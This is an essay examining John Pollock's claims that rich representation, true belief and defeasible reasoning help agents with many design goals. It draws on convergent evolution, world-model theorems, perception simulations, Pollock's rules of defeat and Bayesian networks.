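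Convergence can't establish that a feature is a forced move, because it shows only that the feature was useful to several lineages, not that other lineages would have failed without it. Many animals have survived without intelligence. Jellyfish and sponges, for example, respond to only a few cues. But convergence can be good evidence that a feature is a good trick, which may be all Pollock needs, since he claims only that his features help with many design goals.

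Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, add that intelligence seems to have evolved independently in several other groups, including dolphins, hyenas and the dog family. They find that many of the proposed explanations of great ape intelligence also fit corvids, but think the case needs further study. This evidence for convergence calls for caution, because similar behaviour can have different causes. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* points out that simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour that people take as a sign of planning or of understanding other minds. A crow that hides food where it will be hungry tomorrow might be imagining tomorrow, or it might be following a rule that worked for its ancestors. Pollock's claim is about the machinery inside the agent, so convergence supports it only if the machinery converged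 as well as the behaviour.

### One design goal

Suppose it did, and that crows, apes, dolphins and hyenas all represent, reason and plan in much the same way. These animals have very different bodies, habitats and diets, but natural selection shaped them all for roughly the same goal, which is to spread their genomes. Their convergence would show that certain features help with that goal in a wide range of environments. Pollock needs evidence that the features help with a wide range of goals. A better test for that would keep the environment the same and vary the goal, as in the case of the three owners and their valley.

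His best reply is that reproduction involves many jobs. To leave descendants, an animal has to find food, avoid being eaten, attract a mate and often raise young, and each of these resembles part of what some artificial agent might have to do. This makes the evidence relevant to goals that involve similar jobs. But we can learn little from it about goals that don't, and we can't tell from animals how common those are among all possible goals.

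Selective breeding comes closer to the right kind of test, because people can change what they select animals for. The guppy experiment isn't much use here, since the researchers selected for brain size itself and so could hardly have discovered that large brains serve some other purpose. Dogs are more promising because breeders have selected some for herding sheep and others for guarding, racing or sitting on laps, so one could ask whether the same mental abilities help with all four. But every breed also has to reproduce and get on with people, so the goals still overlap a good deal.

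## Rich mental representation and true belief

The first feature on Pollock's list is "a rather sophisticated system of mental representation". He doesn't explain what makes one system more sophisticated than another, and the phrase could cover quite different things. For example, a robot that delivers post in an office building might have a switch in its bumper that closes when the robot bumps into a chair, making it back away. The switch registers the chair, but the robot can use that information only to back away.

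Suppose the robot also stores the fact that the lift is broken. It can use this fact in deciding to take the stairs, deliver the ground-floor post first or warn another robot. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls a state like this a decoupled representation, because it tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular response.

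If the robot also had a floor plan and knew what its own movements do, it could work out that an untried route through the kitchen leads to the back stairs. Such a robot has a world model, meaning internal information that lets it predict the effects of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term remains loosely defined and can also mean a learned simulator, or a model that generates future observations and actions together.

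The interesting version of Pollock's claim is that a world model helps agents with many different design goals, and that a more detailed model usually helps more. The claim has to be about more than decoupled representations, because it covers only agents that run the doxastic-conative loop, and these already have beliefs that combine with their likes and dislikes to produce actions. If sophisticated representation meant only having such beliefs, the claim would be trivial. Long-range planning requires more, because the agent needs expectations about actions it hasn't tried.

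### The good regulator theorem

Several theorems seem to show that a competent agent must have a model of its surroundings. The best known comes from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature while the weather changes. If the title were true, nothing could control anything well without being a model of it, whatever the purpose of the control.

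The proof is about a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the outcome depends on both the state and the response. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (that is, if it minimises the outcome's entropy). They show that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A heating controller of this kind, for example, would always use the same setting in the same weather. They call this pairing of states with responses a model of the system.

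The theorem uses the word "model" loosely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the pairing could assign the same response to every state. If full power is best in all weather, a heater stuck on full power counts as a model of the weather. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that modelling something normally involves reconstructing the values of its variables, which the theorem doesn't show a regulator has to do. The theorem's standard of success, a predictable outcome, is also odd. A controller that kept the house at exactly 45°C would meet that standard perfectly but be useless to anyone living there.

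The rest of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the result by adding an information bottleneck, which limits what the regulator can carry forward from its observations. Suppose the post robot looks round the building each morning, can keep only a summary of what it saw, and learns the day's task afterwards. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that lets it do every task as well as it could have with everything it saw amounts to a probability for each possible state of the building, given what it saw, and that deserves to be called a model. But if the robot's task were always to water one plant, it could remember only whether the soil was dry.

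The robot must have a model because it doesn't know its task in advance, much like an engineer who has to choose an architecture before knowing what it will be used for.

### What a versatile agent has to know

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that avoids most of these problems. Their agent is in an environment with a finite number of states. It sees which state it is in, someone gives it a goal, and it chooses actions. A simple goal is to reach a state, such as being in the kitchen, either at once or eventually. More complicated goals combine simple ones in sequence (go to the kitchen, then the living room, then the charger) or as alternatives. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

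They assume that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance that any agent could have, so an agent with *δ* = 0.1 does at least 90% as well as possible. Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

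√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Repeating this for every state and action produces a world model. If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.033 for depth 501. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible has the same 0.105 limit if it keeps up that success rate to depth 451. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster than this formula suggests. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is 0.01, the limit for the agent with depth 51 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 0.021, so the estimate could be anything from zero to about three times the true value.

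In the proof, the agent faces a kind of bet. Suppose a coffee machine works 70% of the time, and a robot is going to press its button ten times. Before it starts, the robot has to commit either to getting at most *r* coffees or to getting more than *r*, perhaps by switching on a green or a red light. To have the best chance of success, it should choose "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. An observer who tries each value of *r* and sees the robot switch at 7 can infer, without examining the machine, that it works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred presses instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

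The switch is less sharp in a less careful robot, but it can still be detected. When *r* is 6, the wrong choice succeeds 35% of the time and the right one 65%, so a robot that only has to do half as well as possible could make the wrong choice and still meet that standard. When *r* is 5, the wrong choice succeeds 15% of the time and the right one 85%, so the wrong choice would fall short of it.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Suppose a robot can press a button once, on either of two coffee machines. It only needs to know which machine is more reliable, and it will choose the same one whether the machines work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind places no useful limits on what the individual probabilities could be. The invented door guard, which only reacts to the door in front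 of it, seems to be such an agent.

They also tested a version of the method on artificial agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle deeper goals. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. Even so, the method recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth. This is reassuring about the competence assumption, although the environment was very small.

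The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random, and that some series of actions leads from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, agents that randomise, and less versatile agents. The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is especially awkward for Pollock, because it excludes irreversible actions and his robot warrior is designed to perform one.

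### One agent with many goals

A larger gap between this theorem and Pollock's claim is that the theorem is about a single agent that can pursue many goals, while Pollock is comparing many agents, each with its own design goal. An agent that did only one job could do it very well without being competent at anything else.

Pollock can reply that an agent with a single design goal may still need many goals of its own, as an animal does to reproduce. If designers can't foresee which goals an agent will adopt, they have a reason to give it information that would help with any of them. But how many goals it adopts depends on what it is for, and a door guard may never need more than one. So the theorem supports Pollock where the design goal requires versatility. There may be many such design goals, which would be enough for his claim that the feature helps with many of them.

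Agents may also have to cope with changes in their environment. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues show that this takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose pressing a switch makes a lamp light up and the needle of a meter move at the same moment. A robot that knows how likely each combination of lamp state and needle position is after each action can pursue any goal involving the two, without knowing whether the light moves the needle. But if someone removes the bulb, the robot has to know this to predict what the needle will do.

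Pollock's argument varies the goal, not the surroundings, so the result about goals is the more relevant of the two. Still, an uncooperative environment may well be one where people remove bulbs.

### Models that nobody consults

Even if every versatile agent has a world model in this sense, it doesn't follow that a good architecture contains an explicit one. Imagine a railway with 100 stations and a book that lists the quickest route between every pair. You could use the book to draw a map of the network. But the book contains no map, and a passenger could follow its directions without drawing one.

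Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that connects situations and goals with actions. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give the observer an even larger role in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and argue that an observer can interpret any agent that can perform a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. Being able to interpret an agent this way tells us much less about it than finding a map that it consults.

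An explicit map is easier to update. If a bridge closes, its owner crosses out one line, while the owner of the book has to check up to 4,950 routes. The map also helps with questions the book doesn't cover, such as how to visit five stations in a day. But the book is quicker to use, and someone who only travels between two stations needs just one entry. The better choice depends on how often the network changes, how varied the journeys are and how much time there is to think. Richens and colleagues take their result to favour designs with explicit models, because an agent without one still has to learn how the world behaves. This seems a sensible engineering judgement, but it goes beyond what they proved.

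The theorem is also about what an agent knows, not about its architecture. At most, the theorem requires an architecture that can acquire and store enough information about wherever the agent is.

### Doing without a model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot that needs to know where the wall is can look. As Richens and colleagues describe his view, all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that keep perceiving and acting, without needing to learn explicit representations. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from people's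 offices.

Looking has advantages over remembering, because the world is never out of date and takes up no memory. It works as long as the agent can see what it needs to know in time to act on it. The post robot can look whether the corridor is clear. But it can't see from the ground floor that a door on the third floor is locked, so it may get there and have to go back for the key. Herbert's job rarely depended on anything out of sight. Robots like Herbert are therefore good evidence that some design goals don't require an explicit model, but weaker evidence that no goal does.

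Brooks's position is also easier to reconcile with the theorem about versatile agents than it may seem, because he objected to central, explicit models and the theorem doesn't require one. But the theorem does count against the hope that a robot could become versatile without learning, in some form, how its surroundings respond to its actions.

Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman raised a different problem in the 1980s. They argued that the more an agent can express in its internal language, the harder it may be to work out what follows from the facts it has stored. If the post robot has a plain list of which parcel is in which room, it can look up the answer. But it might also be able to store that a parcel is in room 5, 6 or 7. Ten such facts about different parcels allow for 59,049 combinations, and twenty allow for about 3.5 billion. If the robot also has rules about which combinations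 are possible, no known method of drawing conclusions is fast in every case.

A small addition to a language can make reasoning with it much slower. Levesque and Brachman studied a simple language that could describe, for example, a person whose children are all doctors. A program could quickly check whether one description was a special case of another. They then allowed the language to single out some of the children, so that it could describe a person whose adult children are all doctors. With this addition, the check became intractable, meaning that, as far as anyone knows, its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the descriptions.

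These are worst cases, and a robot with a rich language could use most of it sparingly. Pollock doesn't expect an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, since he thinks no real agent could. But the result means that a more sophisticated system of representation can be worse, even for an agent with a lot to represent. The designer has to decide which facts are worth being able to express, and that depends on the agent's work.

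### True belief as a measure

If it is hard to say how rich a representation should be, perhaps we can at least say that it should be accurate. We could then rank architectures by how well they lead to true beliefs. This standard looks neutral, because whether a belief is true doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

Pollock considers three ways of measuring success at true belief and finds that an absurd agent could do perfectly on each. Such an agent would get little done. If we want an agent to have as many true beliefs as possible, it can believe everything. If we want it to have only true beliefs, it can believe nothing. If we want the highest ratio of true beliefs to false ones, it can believe only tautologies, such as that it is either raining or not raining.

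We could rule out all three by giving the agents a fixed list of questions and counting the right and wrong answers. But someone would have to choose the questions, and an agent that knew how many whiskers a tiger had, but not whether it was about to pounce, would do well on some lists and badly on others. Pollock concludes that agents should pursue interesting truth, meaning truth that is particularly useful in deciding how to act. A measure of interesting truth depends on the agent's goals, so it is no more neutral than the choice of those goals.

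Pollock adds that even where a truth is relevant, an approximation may be more useful. It would be hard to walk across your front lawn if you had to solve a problem in quantum mechanics first, so it is better to have rules of thumb, such as that you are apt to fall if you try to walk over the tricycle. That rule, as Pollock words it, is probably true, so the example doesn't quite show that a falsehood can be more useful than a truth. A gardener who lays out a lawn as if the earth were flat is a clearer example, since the earth isn't flat but allowing for its curvature would waste time.

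Truth is still important. Pollock agrees that it is desirable to have true beliefs about whether a tiger is about to eat you, and the philosopher Hilary Kornblith has argued that every goal gives an agent a reason to seek truth. But two agents could both have good reason to seek truth and need entirely different truths.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Some researchers think that natural selection works against accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens et al., 2021) describes animals competing for territories that contain different amounts of some resource. An animal can't observe the amount directly and has only a limited range of sensations. More of the resource is not always better, since too much water, for example, can kill an animal just as too little can.

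An animal that follows the "Truth" strategy works out which amount most probably caused each sensation and picks the territory where that amount has the highest payoff. An animal that follows the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the amounts that could have caused each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the territory with the highest average. According to the theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, "Fitness-only" does consistently better, by a margin that increases with the number of possible sensations.

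For example, suppose a bird sees a red gleam in one bush and dull berries in another. The gleam has a 0.4 probability of coming from ripe berries, which are worth 10, and a 0.3 probability each of coming from a beetle or a dead leaf, neither of which the bird can eat. The dull berries are certainly there and are worth 6. A bird using the Truth strategy takes the gleam for ripe berries, flies to the first bush and gets 4 on average. A bird using the Fitness-only strategy flies to the second bush and gets 6.

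The first bird loses because it acts as if its best guess were certain, not because its picture of the world is too accurate. The second bird uses more information about the world, since it needs the probabilities of berries, beetles and leaves to calculate its average. A designer who wanted an agent to act on accurate beliefs would include beliefs about how likely things are. So the theorem is a good argument for taking uncertainty into account, but it gives little reason not to represent the world.

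Selection could, however, build the averages into the bird, so that it saw one bush as a 4 and the other as a 6 and had no idea that either contained berries. This is closer to the interface theory of perception, which Prakash and colleagues take their theorem to support. According to this theory, what we see is like the icons on a computer screen, which help us to use the machine while hiding how it works. In a companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask whether the structures we experience, such as order and symmetry, also exist in the world. According to Dalla Riva's summary in *Between Interface and Truth*, they found that the payoffs for a single task almost never preserve such structures when the world has many possible states.

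A bird that sees only payoffs lacks information it needs when its needs change. If a hawk appears, the bird has to know which bush is thicker, and it can't learn that from the payoffs 4 and 6. Even a single need may require more information than a payoff provides. Dalla Riva reports Anderson's 2015 argument that an animal may be able to tell that something is wrong but not in which direction. A frog that perceives a pool only as bad for its eggs doesn't know whether to look for saltier or fresher water.

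### Perception for changing goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested what happens when the same perception has to serve several goals. They simulated agents that choose among resources of 11 sizes but see each resource only as red or green. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if every resource it sees as one colour is smaller than every resource it sees as the other. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this condition. If middling sizes are the most valuable, the best colouring for that one goal makes them green and both extremes red, which is not accurate.

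Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that coloured the resources at random. An agent made 100 choices in its lifetime and knew which payoffs applied before each one. It worked out which colour was worth more on average and chose a resource of that colour. It could act differently when the payoffs changed, but its colouring was fixed. Agents that collected more had more offspring, which inherited their colouring with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each of nine conditions, which differed in the number of payoff sets.

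With a single set of payoffs, an accurate colouring became the most common in only 8% of the simulations. The figure rose to 12% with five sets, passed 50% with 200 and reached 97% with 2,000. Many of the randomly chosen goals were very similar, however, and accuracy required far fewer goals when they differed more. In further simulations with two sets of payoffs, accurate colourings won about 10% of the time when the sets were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by half and 100% when they overlapped by only a tenth.

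This is encouraging for Pollock because, unlike the evidence from crows and apes, it varies the goal while keeping the world the same. But the accuracy is very modest. Over 80% of the final agents in the condition with 2,000 sets of payoffs split the resources near the middle, into five sizes of one colour and six of the other, so they could only tell large from small.

The result also depends on the agents' being unable to change how they perceive things when their goal changes. An earlier draft of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* claims that fitness functions that change in more complex ways increase the pressure against accurate perception, the opposite of what Berke and colleagues found. If an agent could switch to a new set of colours for each goal, it wouldn't need one accurate set. Berke and colleagues think that human vision can't do this, since a visual illusion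 persists even when you know about it, but they admit that the question is controversial. They also say that there have to be more tasks than features the agent can perceive. Otherwise perception could devote a separate feature to each task. An engineer could give a robot separate sensors for separate jobs, so the result may not apply to every architecture even if it applies to human vision.

Increasing the number of goals favours accuracy about size only if resources of similar size have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues point out that if payoffs had nothing to do with size, perceiving size would be useless and no colouring would have an advantage.

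Dalla Riva turns this into a general theorem about agents whose perception is the same for every task. Selection favours distinguishing between two states of the world if the difference matters for some of the tasks, and there is no penalty for confusing them if it doesn't. How much harm it does to confuse states *w*₁ and *w*₂ depends on how often they occur and on

*σ*²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E[(*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²],

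where *f*(*w*) is the value of state *w* for a particular task, and E is an average over tasks that gives more weight to those that are more frequent or more important. Adding new kinds of task never reduces the number of distinctions worth making. But an agent that can't make them all has to choose, and the best choice depends on the weights.

Suppose a robot climbs cliffs on 99 days out of 100 and collects crystals on the other. Two kinds of crystal differ in value by 10, but only on collecting days, so their average squared difference is 1. Loose and firm rock differ in value by 3, but only on climbing days, so their average squared difference is about 8.9. If all four states are equally common and the robot can make only one of these distinctions, it should learn to tell loose rock from firm. If it collected crystals every other day, the averages would be 50 for the crystals and 4.5 for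 the rock, and it should learn to tell the crystals apart instead.

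## Deductive and defeasible reasoning

Pollock's starting point for OSCAR is that an agent's representations, however rich, cover very little of the world. Suppose you want to adopt a kitten. You know a little about a few of the world's kittens and nothing about the rest, but you can still choose one. Your knowledge of generalisations is just as sparse. Most people don't know most of the useful ones, such as those about how to repair cars or where the fish are biting.

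Pollock calls this pervasive ignorance, and argues that it prevents an agent from relying on deduction alone. A deductive argument can establish only what its premises already guarantee. To compare your watch with a clock tower, for example, you look at the tower and then at the watch. By the time you read the watch you can no longer see the tower, so you have to assume that the clock's hands haven't jumped. Nothing you have seen guarantees this, but without such assumptions you could never discover that your watch is three minutes fast.

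An agent whose conclusions go beyond its evidence will sometimes be wrong, so it needs a way to retract them. This applies whatever the agent's goals are, since a robot warrior, a fox and a delivery robot all see only part of their surroundings. Defeasible reasoning is therefore the best candidate on Pollock's list for a goal-neutral feature.

Even here, the goal matters a little. A robot that guards a door doesn't need to know about kittens, because only ignorance of facts relevant to its job can hurt it. But it still has to rely on a sensor, which a leaf may be covering. An agent built solely to prove theorems of logic is a real exception, because its results have to be deductive. An agent that makes a single decision on the evidence in front of it is a partial exception, because it has to go beyond that evidence but will never need to retract a conclusion.

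### How one argument defeats another

In Pollock's theory, an argument is a series of inferences that starts from what the agent perceives or already accepts. Some reasons are conclusive, meaning they logically guarantee their conclusions. Others, called prima facie reasons, support their conclusions unless something defeats them.

If an object looks red, that is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. Pollock imagines that Claudio, a colleague he trusts, tells him that the object isn't red. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. Pollock might instead learn that the object is lit by red lamps, which can make things of other colours look red. This is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the object's appearance indicates its colour, but not a reason to think that it is some other colour.

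An agent with many arguments has to work out which of them to accept. Pollock has four rules for simple cases:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if and only if it is a starting point, such as a perception, or at least one undefeated argument supports it.
2. An argument is undefeated if and only if every inference in it is undefeated.
3. If an undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of the inferences in another argument, that other argument is defeated.
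4. If no undefeated argument supports such a defeater, the argument is undefeated.

Suppose you see a ball in a shop and it looks red. You have no argument against trusting its appearance, so by rule 4 your argument is undefeated, and by rule 1 so is the conclusion that the ball is red. Then a shop assistant tells you that the lamps are red. You have no reason to doubt him, so by rule 4 you now have an undefeated argument for an undercutting defeater. By rule 3, your argument from the ball's appearance is defeated, and by rule 1 you should stop believing that the ball is red. But you shouldn't conclude that it isn't red, because red balls also look red under red lamps.

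Finally, the manager tells you that the assistant was talking about the lamps in the next room. This undercuts your inference from the assistant's statement to the colour of the lamps here, so by rule 3 the argument about the lamps is defeated. No undefeated argument now attacks your original one, so by rule 4 you can again believe that the ball is red.

The rules don't work properly when two arguments attack each other, as in the earlier case of Jones and Smith, whom you trust equally and who disagree about whether it is raining. Each argument's status depends on the other's. By rule 3, if either argument is undefeated, the other is defeated, and the rules allow this either way round. The arguments can't both be undefeated, because each would then defeat the other, and they can't both be defeated, because rule 4 would then make each of them undefeated. Yet both should be defeated, since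 you should have no opinion about whether it is raining.

Pollock's 1995 solution is to consider every way of assigning statuses that fits the rules, and to accept an argument only if it is undefeated in all of them. Jones's argument fails in one assignment and Smith's fails in the other, so you accept neither. Pollock calls this collective defeat. He treats a fair lottery with a million tickets in the same way. Each ticket will very probably lose, but you can't conclude that every ticket will lose, because you know that one will win. The arguments defeat one another, and you can conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

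Other rules are possible, and for some purposes they seem better. Suppose Jones tells you that there is a burglar in the kitchen, and Smith tells you that the burglar is in the cellar, not the kitchen. Whichever you believe, there is a burglar in the house. But Pollock accepts a conclusion only if some single argument for it is undefeated in every assignment. If your only arguments rely on the burglar being in the kitchen or on his being in the cellar, neither meets this condition, so under Pollock's rule you should withhold belief about whether there is a burglar at all. Pollock defends this by appealing to rule 1. Someone deciding whether to phone the police might reasonably want a less cautious rule, and OSCAR's users can replace Pollock's method of computing defeat with another.

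Reasons also differ in strength. If Smith were more reliable than Jones, a reasoner should believe Smith. OSCAR takes account of such differences, but Pollock was not confident that it did so correctly.

### What deduction adds

Deduction lets an agent combine its beliefs. If a robot believes that all the parcels for the third floor are in the van, and that this parcel is for the third floor, it can infer that this parcel is in the van. Deduction also exposes conflicts between beliefs. Suppose an agent concludes of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, but also believes that one ticket will win. If the agent couldn't work out that these beliefs contradict each other, it would go on holding all of them.

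No finite agent can draw every consequence of its beliefs, if only because there are infinitely many. If it is raining, it follows that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or snowing or foggy, and so on. Even checking existing beliefs for consistency can be too much work, although shortcuts often help. *Resource Bounded Agents*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that only 140 logically independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10⁴² items to check, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. That figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 statements can each be true or false. The article describes the items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.

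In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that, for languages that can express "all" and "some", no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises. So an agent that reasons in such a language can't wait until it has ruled out every possible argument against a conclusion before acting on it. Pollock infers that its reasoning has to be "doubly defeasible", meaning that the agent may have to withdraw a conclusion either because it learns something new or because it thinks longer about what it already knew. A detective, for example, might clear a suspect after thinking again about the evidence she already had.

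This second kind of defeasibility matters less for simple agents. The door guard can express so little that it could run through every available argument in an instant. It has to revise its conclusions when its sensor reading changes, but it would gain nothing from reasoning for longer.

### Could an agent use probabilities instead?

An agent might also cope with ignorance by giving each proposition a probability, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright, and adjusting the probabilities as it learns more. Suppose half the balls in the shop are red, and under white lamps 98% of the red balls and 2% of the others look red. A ball that looks red is then red with probability 0.98. If everything looks red under red lamps, learning that the lamps are red brings the probability back to 0.5. This update has the same effect as an undercutting defeater but needs no separate theory of defeat.

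The two approaches give different results in the weather case. If it rains one day in five, and Jones and Smith are equally reliable, their reports cancel out and the probability of rain stays at 0.2. That estimate is more useful than having no opinion for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Pollock objects that no agent could store all the probabilities it would need. A full probability distribution includes a probability for every combination of true and false propositions. Two propositions have four combinations, three have eight, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Pollock cites estimates that the universe contains between 10⁸⁰ and 10⁸⁵ elementary particles. *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a textbook chapter, makes much the same point and adds that it would be impossible to get so many numbers from a human expert.

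The textbook solution is a Bayesian network, which records only the direct connections between propositions. Each proposition has a few "parents", the propositions it directly depends on, and a table giving its probability for each combination of true and false parents. In an example from the National University of Singapore's *Bayesian Networks* (2004), a network of five propositions needs 10 numbers, while the full distribution needs 31. With 300 propositions and at most five parents each, no table has more than 2⁵ = 32 rows, so the network needs at most 300 × 32 = 9,600 numbers, few enough for any phone to store.

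Pollock (2009) replies in *Probabilities for AI* that this may solve the storage problem, but that the agent still has to know which propositions are independent of each other. Researchers often assume independence wherever they see no connection, but assumptions that each seem natural can contradict each other. In his example, the building codes allow only commercial buildings to be grey or to have more than one storey. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 buildings are commercial, 100 are grey and 200 are multi-storey. If colour and height are independent among all the buildings, 20 are both grey and multi-storey. If they are independent among the commercial buildings, 50 are.

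Pollock concludes that agents should assume independence defeasibly, and in *Probable Probabilities* he argues that this is reasonable when they have no information to the contrary. So he can say that people already reason defeasibly when they build a network.

Pollock also has a formula for combining evidence. He supposes that a patient's symptoms make the probability of a disease 0.6. A positive result on one test alone would raise it to 0.8, and a positive result on another alone would raise it to 0.75. If both are positive, his formula gives 0.889. A Bayesian network in which the disease is the only parent of each test gives the same answer. The initial odds are 3 to 2, the first result multiplies them by 8/3, and the second doubles them, which makes 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.889. In this case, the two sides agree on the number but disagree about what justifies it.

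Independence assumptions can also come from data. *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (2024) proves that finding a network with few parameters is computationally hard, and shows how much data is enough to recover a close approximation if such a network exists. But more data might overturn a network learned from a sample, so Pollock seems right that the agent can't avoid tentative conclusions. That doesn't mean it has to reach them through arguments and defeaters.

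Pollock gives an example that he thinks no network could handle. There are 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The arm always succeeds with a dry block, but only one time in ten with a greasy one. Each block removed earns $100, each press costs $2, and there are 300 turns. Most people quickly see that they should press every button once. Pollock claims that a network would need a separate probability for every set of blocks that might still be on the table, which is more than 2³⁰⁰ probabilities.

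This seems mistaken. The network could include the proposition that a block is greasy for each block. Whether a block comes off then depends only on that proposition and on whether someone presses the button, so a few numbers per block are enough. If exactly 150 blocks are greasy, the network also needs a running count, but that adds only tens of thousands of numbers.

In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij goes further and defines reasons and defeaters in terms of probability. On this account, the strength of a reason is the probability of its conclusion given its premises, and new circumstances defeat the reason only if they make that probability zero or rule out the premises. This standard for defeat is stricter than Pollock's. Since a ball under red lamps still has a 0.5 probability of being red, the lamps would weaken the reason to believe it is red without defeating it.

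Verheij also sets aside Pollock's concern with what a finite agent can compute. Pollock objects that if justification worked like probability, people would have been justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, because necessary truths have probability 1. Verheij accepts this consequence for ideal justification, which he distinguishes from the justification people actually had. That is reasonable as an account of the ideal, but an engineer still needs to know what an agent should believe before it finds the proof.

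### Fast routines and simple rules

Some agents manage without much reasoning of either kind. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, the second chapter of *Rational Cognition*, Pollock explains that inflexible modules are fast because of their built-in assumptions about the environment. The routine for catching a baseball works only if nothing interferes with the ball's flight, so if the ball is going to bounce off a telephone pole, the catcher has to wait and see which way it goes. Pollock thinks that modules probably handle most everyday reasoning about probabilities too, and he doubts that any agent could survive in a hostile world by reasoning alone. He grants that an agent could have modules and no reasoning at all, as many moderately sophisticated animals may.

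Defeasible reasoning may not be the only way to cope with ignorance, because modules also reach conclusions that the evidence doesn't guarantee and revise them as the evidence changes. A catcher can change his mind about where the ball will land without considering any arguments. But a module can't take account of something its design doesn't allow for, such as a remark about the lamps in a shop.

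The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can do as well as elaborate reasoning, or better, in environments that suit them. One such rule is the recognition heuristic. If you have heard of only one of two cities, you guess that it is the larger. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. At the University of Chicago, 62% correctly chose San Diego. At the University of Munich, 100% did, although the German students presumably knew less about American cities. Probably many of them had never heard of San Antonio and so could use the heuristic, while most of the Americans had heard of both cities and couldn't. Pollock includes something that sounds similar, "the familiarity heuristic", in his list of modules in *Rational Agents*.

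One pair of cities is not much evidence about how often ignorance helps. The example is also out of date. In the 2020 census, San Antonio had about 1.43 million inhabitants and San Diego about 1.39 million, so a student who relied on recognition today would get the answer wrong. Someone who had read the census figures could override the heuristic, as Pollock recommends, but the reasoning needed to do so takes time and hardware. It is worth including only if it catches enough serious mistakes, and a designer might sensibly leave it out of the door guard.

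### The same mechanism with different settings

Two agents can also share a way of reasoning but need to use it differently. Suppose two robots each look after a pump, and both have evidence that puts the probability of a dangerous fault at 0.3. The first pump is in a hospital that has a spare. Stopping it when nothing is wrong carries a loss of 1, and failing to stop it when there is a fault carries a loss of 9. The second is in a laboratory, where stopping it would ruin a long experiment but a burnt-out pump is cheap to replace. There, a false alarm carries a loss of 9 and a missed fault a loss of 1.

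Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Stopping the pump costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and leaving it on costs *pM*. It is therefore better to stop the pump if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 0.1 in the hospital and 0.9 in the laboratory, so with the same evidence the hospital robot should stop its pump and the laboratory robot should leave its pump running. Over 1,000 such occasions, the hospital's total loss averages 700 if the robot stops the pump and 2,700 if it leaves the pump running. The laboratory's total loss averages 6,300 if the robot stops the pump and 300 if it leaves the pump running.

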